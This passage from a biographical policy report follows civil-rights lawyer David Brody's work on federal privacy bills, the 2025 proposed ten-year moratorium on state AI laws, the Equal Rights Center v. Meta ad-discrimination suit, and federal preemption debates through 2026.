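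On data minimization, he compared privacy with public health: "We do not allow individuals to consent to more arsenic in their drinking water". He again wanted people to be able to sue over violations of the rule. He told Representative Darren Soto that the ADPPA would have let them sue over the collection, processing, retention and transfer of sensitive data, but the new draft covered only transfers. If a store secretly collected and kept customers' face scans, the customers could sue only if the store passed the scans to someone else.

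Brody also thought the draft's definition of "covered algorithm" was far too broad. It would include any use of a computer, so a company might have to assess a simple calculator. He recommended the narrower definition in the Online Civil Rights Act and wanted companies to be exempt from further requirements if harm was not plausible.

The next day he spoke to Justin Hendrix, editor of Tech Policy Press. In Hendrix (2024), *Securing Privacy Rights to Advance Civil Rights*, Brody described privacy rules as "the building codes of the internet". He feared that without them companies would keep sorting people by race and sex, and that people would lose opportunities without knowing why.

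### The dispute over lawsuits and costs

Business groups mostly supported a national privacy law, but many disliked private lawsuits. In 2022, critics of the ADPPA warned of frivolous cases brought by "a host of private lawyers for hire", according to Reason's *Trade Associations, Chamber of Commerce Warn of Danger in Data Privacy Bill*. At the 2024 hearing, Maureen Ohlhausen, a former FTC commissioner who represented an industry coalition, objected that the limits on arbitration would invite class actions, according to SIFMA's *House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2024). The industry group TechNet (2024) also wanted a law that "mitigates abusive lawsuits".

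Brody had answered part of this in 2022. The ADPPA would have given companies time to fix a problem before anyone could seek a court order against them. He said judges already dismiss such requests if the company has stopped and is unlikely to start again, so the extra step would only give lawyers something else to argue about. This is convincing for court orders, but companies worry more about damages. A large class action can push a company to settle even a weak case, and the fixed damages in both model bills would increase that pressure.

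Those sums are meant to make it worthwhile for lawyers to take cases in which the provable loss is small. A renter who loses an apartment because of a faulty score may be able to prove only that she wasted a $40 application fee. Three times that is $120, and few lawyers would take the case for that amount. Brody argued more broadly that Black Americans historically could not rely on the government to enforce their rights, which is why nearly every major civil-rights law lets people sue. Kara Frederick of the conservative Heritage Foundation unexpectedly agreed with him at the hearing that private lawsuits were critical.

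The other objection was cost. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber APRA Letter* (2024) called for strong preemption so that businesses would have one national set of rules. The Connected Commerce Council (2024), which represents small and medium-sized businesses, said APRA raised "serious concerns" for small firms. Brody answered that strong rules build customers' trust and that his narrower definition would spare companies whose software is harmless.

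That helps a bakery that uses AI to plan its bread orders, but not a landlord with six apartments who buys a tenant-screening program. The Online Civil Rights Act counts any "non-de minimis adverse effect" as harm, so the landlord would need an independent auditor before using the program and again every year. The Committee exempted small businesses from audits in 2019 but not in 2023. Congress could fix this by letting small deployers rely on the developer's audit, though that audit might miss problems that arise only in a particular building or city.

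### What reached later bills

Lamont (2024) reported in *FPF Statement on the House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee* that a House subcommittee unanimously approved a revised APRA on May 23, 2024. In June, before a planned vote in the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the committee's leaders released another version without the civil-rights provisions or the requirement to assess algorithms. They canceled the vote on June 27, and APRA expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

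Other bills resemble the Committee's models. Senator Edward Markey's 2019 privacy bill would also have let people sue companies over data-driven discrimination, as Free Press noted in *The Privacy Bill of Rights Act Protects People*. That November, Representatives Anna Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren introduced a bill with similar civil-rights protections, according to Free Press' *The Eshoo-Lofgren Online Privacy Act Recognizes That Privacy Rights Are Civil Rights* (2019). Free Press pointed out the similarities but did not say the sponsors had copied anything. Brody publicly supported a later bill on algorithmic discrimination by Markey and Representative Doris Matsui, and the Committee then used that bill as a source for the Online Civil Rights Act.

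There is better evidence of influence on the AI Civil Rights Act, which Markey introduced in September 2024. Like the Online Civil Rights Act, it would ban algorithmic discrimination, require independent audits before and after deployment, and let individuals sue. Fox News reported that Damon Hewitt said the Committee was proud to partner with the bill's sponsors. This shows that they worked together, but not which provisions came from the Committee or from Brody. Congress has not passed the bill, and in 2026 the Lawyers' Committee was still asking the public to support it.

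## Work since leaving the Lawyers' Committee, 2025 and 2026

Brody's sabbatical began in the first months of 2025. The nonprofit Code for Science & Society wrote in an undated announcement, *Welcoming Four New Members to our Board of Directors*, that it began "earlier this year". The announcement mentions about a year of overlap with board members who leave in late 2026, which points to 2025. By May 27, 2025, Brody was signing articles as the Digital Justice Initiative's former director. No public source gives the exact day or the reason Brody left.

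The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law announced in *Organization Expands Ongoing Work to Defend Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* that it had hired Leah Frazier to succeed Brody. Frazier had spent most of her career at the FTC, where she brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used facial recognition to identify likely shoplifters, in a way that disproportionately harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. The announcement is undated, but Frazier commented as director on a court ruling of July 24, 2025.

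In May 2025 Brody was affiliated with the Multiracial Democracy Project at George Washington University Law School. The project supports research and public education on race and democracy, including the effects of AI, according to its *About the Project*. Brody already knew people there. Its founder, Spencer Overton, had thanked him for early exchanges about an article on AI and racial harms to democracy (Overton 2025), and its executive director, Lisa Bornstein, was once a vice president at the Lawyers' Committee.

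Brody's duties at the project are unknown, and he may have been affiliated with it only briefly. His November 2025 author biography omits the affiliation. GW Law (2026) also omits it when describing the technology initiative that the project launched in January 2026 under another director, Dhanaraj Thakur.

### The article on the ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's budget bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Five days later, Brody argued in Tech Policy Press that the ban would reach far beyond AI and block nearly all state civil law wherever someone made meaningful use of a computer. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the provision's text.

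The ban covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", and Brody concentrated on the last term. The bill defined it as a computational process, derived from AI, statistical modeling or "data analytics", that issues a "simplified output" and materially influences or replaces a human decision. Nearly every program analyzes data, so he thought "data analytics" covered nearly every program. The bill listed scores, classifications and recommendations as examples of simplified outputs but did not limit the term to them, and Brody took it to mean anything a computer produces short of raw binary code. An output can also materially influence a decision without being the main reason for it. He concluded that the definition covered "any meaningful use of a computer".

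He had made the same complaint about the American Privacy Rights Act a year earlier. An overly broad definition in that bill would have burdened companies with assessing harmless software, while one in the moratorium would have freed them from state law.

Brody argued that the ban would reach state laws that do not mention AI. The bill applied to any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the covered systems. He reasoned that all laws regulate something, so any law would fall under the ban if someone tried to apply it to a covered system, including contract law and tort law (the law of negligence and other civil wrongs).

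He also read the word "enforce" broadly. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court applied constitutional limits to a libel suit between private parties because the state court was applying a state rule. Brody inferred that private suits would also count as state enforcement under the moratorium. On that reading, if a hospital's software missed a tumor, the patient could not sue for malpractice under state law. The bill exempted systems outside interstate commerce, but few systems connected to the internet would qualify.

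### The word "and"

The House had exempted laws to the extent that breaking them carries a criminal penalty, so states could still prosecute fraud or stalking. A civil law could escape the ban only if it met these conditions:

1. Its primary purpose and effect is to help people deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
2. It imposes no substantive requirement on AI systems, unless the requirement comes from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treats other systems with "comparable functions" in the same way.
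3. It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable and equal for comparable systems.

The bill joined the conditions with "and", so a law had to meet all of them. A state's contract law meets the second condition because it treats software like anything else, but it fails the first because nobody enacted it to promote AI. Brody thought meeting both was "practically impossible".

He slightly overstated this, because a state law that sped up permits for AI systems and imposed no requirements on them would meet every condition. But the exception would protect little else, and no ordinary civil-rights law. Brody noted that replacing "and" with "or" would not have fixed the exception, because any law that charged no fee would then be exempt from the ban, whatever else it required.

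He also found a problem in the phrase "comparable functions". If the covered systems include any meaningful use of a computer, they have to be compared with something done without one. A rule against turning away customers because of their race can apply equally to a shop and a website, but a rule against landlords using shared software to push up rents may have no offline equivalent, so it might not survive.

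### Narrower readings

Supporters of the moratorium read it differently. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could still use consumer-protection laws that did not target AI. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* treated each condition as a separate exception and concluded that general laws against deceptive practices could still apply. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* said anti-discrimination laws would likely survive.

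The bill's sponsors probably wanted this, but judges would have had to disregard the word "and" to read the bill that way. A briefing on the Senate Commerce Committee's website supported Brody's position, warning that the ban would block civil suits over fraud, wrongful death and discrimination.

The weakest step in Brody's argument is his reading of "simplified output". Courts usually try to give every word in a statute meaning, and his reading gives "simplified" almost none. A credit score reduces a long financial history to one number, while an email program just delivers the message. If a judge accepted that distinction, many of the contracts Brody worried about would be safe, and his warning that the provision could "break the internet" would look exaggerated.

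His prediction of five to ten years of litigation is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on whether he was right about how the cases would end. One contributor to a collection of expert views in Tech Policy Press said it was "absolutely unclear" how far the moratorium extended. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, later found very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means in such proposals.

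### A test case: college ads on Facebook

One of Brody's examples was a suit he had helped prepare. On February 11, 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a nonprofit advocacy group, sued Meta in the District of Columbia. The group alleged that Facebook and Instagram steer ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025). The Washington committee, a separate organization, worked on the case with Brody's former employer.

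The District is not a state, and the moratorium did not define "State", so suppose someone brings the same suit under a state's civil-rights law. Meta's software predicts which ad suits each user and shows it with no employee involved, so it is an automated decision system even on a narrow definition. The plaintiff wants a court to apply state law to that system, which Brody would count as enforcement. The criminal exemption does not apply because the suit is civil. The civil-rights law fails the first condition because the legislature passed it to stop discrimination, not to promote AI. If a judge reads "and" literally, the plaintiff loses without the court considering whether Meta discriminated.

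A judge who treated the conditions as separate exceptions would then ask whether the law applies equally to comparable systems. The plaintiff could point out that the same law would forbid a newspaper's salespeople from keeping ads for good colleges out of its editions for Black neighborhoods. Meta could answer that no newspaper chooses a different ad for every reader. The plaintiff would have the better argument, since the law forbids the same conduct in both cases, but she would still have to pay lawyers to argue it.

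### The patchwork argument and the Senate vote

Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. State and local legislatures had enacted or were considering about 1,000 AI bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately, and asked for a "time out" while Congress worked on national rules. Obernolte said the moratorium would help small companies most. He also argued that state legislators become attached to their own laws and then resist federal ones, as he believed they had done with privacy.

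Small companies do find it harder to track many laws, but few companies would face more than a handful. The count of 1,000 includes bills that had not passed, and many state laws cover one narrow use, such as deepfakes or self-driving cars. Europe also had a common AI law to replace national ones, whereas the House would have suspended state laws with no federal replacement. Brody added that businesses rely on state law to enforce contracts.

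The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the provision on June 5. Its version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *AI Law Preemption Report*, 2025). Some Republicans objected to putting those grants at risk, and some thought their own states had good AI laws (Axios, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of artists' voices. Brody had also listed that law among those at risk.

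On June 29 Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, agreed on a compromise. They cut the ban to five years and tried to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, warned the same evening that the exemptions seemed not to cover the laws they were meant to protect. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers*, objected that the new text would block any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI systems.

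Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day and joined Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1. The vote was a defeat for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

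There is no evidence that Brody's article changed any votes. Many others were campaigning against the provision, including a group of 520 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, that had signed a letter to Congress. Because the moratorium never became law, no court decided whether his reading was right.

### Old consumer law and new algorithms

On July 24, 2025, the District's Superior Court refused to dismiss any of the claims in the suit against Meta. Brody wrote about the decision for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025). He disclosed that he had led the legal team that investigated and developed the case, so his praise for it is not neutral.

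The evidence goes back several years. In one study, researchers bought job ads with identical targeting. Facebook showed the lumber ads to an audience that was 90 percent male and the supermarket cashier ads to one that was 85 percent female. In another study, researchers ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and found significant gender bias only on Facebook. Meta settled a federal housing suit by agreeing to reduce such steering in ads for housing, jobs and credit. The settlement did not cover education ads, so the Equal Rights Center could still challenge steering in those.

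Besides discrimination, the Center accuses Meta of deceiving consumers. Meta tells users that it picks the most relevant ads for each of them. The Center argues that if Meta actually relies on racial stereotypes, it is misdescribing its product and hiding something users would want to know. Brody traced this idea to two FTC cases from 1968, in which the agency found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising apartments without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. He recommended the approach to state attorneys general, partly because a consumer-protection claim might succeed even if courts weaken disparate-impact law.

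Meta argues in its defense that it shows people what is most relevant to them and that any differences even out at scale. Brody replied by citing *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railroad had defended its segregated dining cars by pointing to low demand from Black passengers. The Supreme Court held that average demand did not justify refusing a seat to a particular passenger.

The precedent fits the argument about averages well but the facts less closely, because the railroad openly sorted passengers by race, while Meta's software may be responding to what each person has clicked on. The July ruling decided only that the conduct the Center alleges would break the law. The Center still has to prove what the software does, and judges in other states do not have to follow the ruling.

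### Federal preemption in December 2026

Since the Senate vote, the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a statute. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

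EPIC, where Brody was by then a director, has opposed each of these steps. Its executive director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). But a state may weaken its law before a court rules on that question. In May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notice.

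In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the moratorium, released a draft bill. It would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but only those on AI development (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws and rules for companies that use AI.

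On November 19, Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. As of early December, Congress had passed none of this, and Democrats were due to take over the House in January.

A suit like the one against Meta relies on general civil-rights and consumer law, so it would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. Meta might argue that it is a developer as well as a user of its advertising system, but a ban on discrimination is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. Floor preemption would meet the condition Brody set in 2024, when he told Congress that a federal privacy law had to be at least as strong as the state laws it displaced.

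### Board seats and a new nonprofit

EPIC (2026) announced on January 2, 2026, that it had appointed Brody to its board, along with two law professors, Katherine Strandburg of New York University and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. Brody had previously been a fellow at EPIC. The organization said it planned to expand its work on state policy and enforcement.

Brody had joined the board of Code for Science & Society by November 2025. The organization is a *fiscal sponsor*, meaning it provides a legal and financial home for projects that are not separate nonprofits. One of these projects is MetaDocencia, whose co-founder Laura Acion joined the board at the same time as Brody.

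In a later biography, Code for Science & Society calls Brody "a nonprofit founder and executive director". It lists the Digital Justice Initiative separately as a previous job, so the phrase seems to refer to a new organization. Neither that biography nor EPIC's gives the organization's name, and its purpose and launch date are not public either. Brody's latest known article or public statement on AI is the Brookings article of November 2025.
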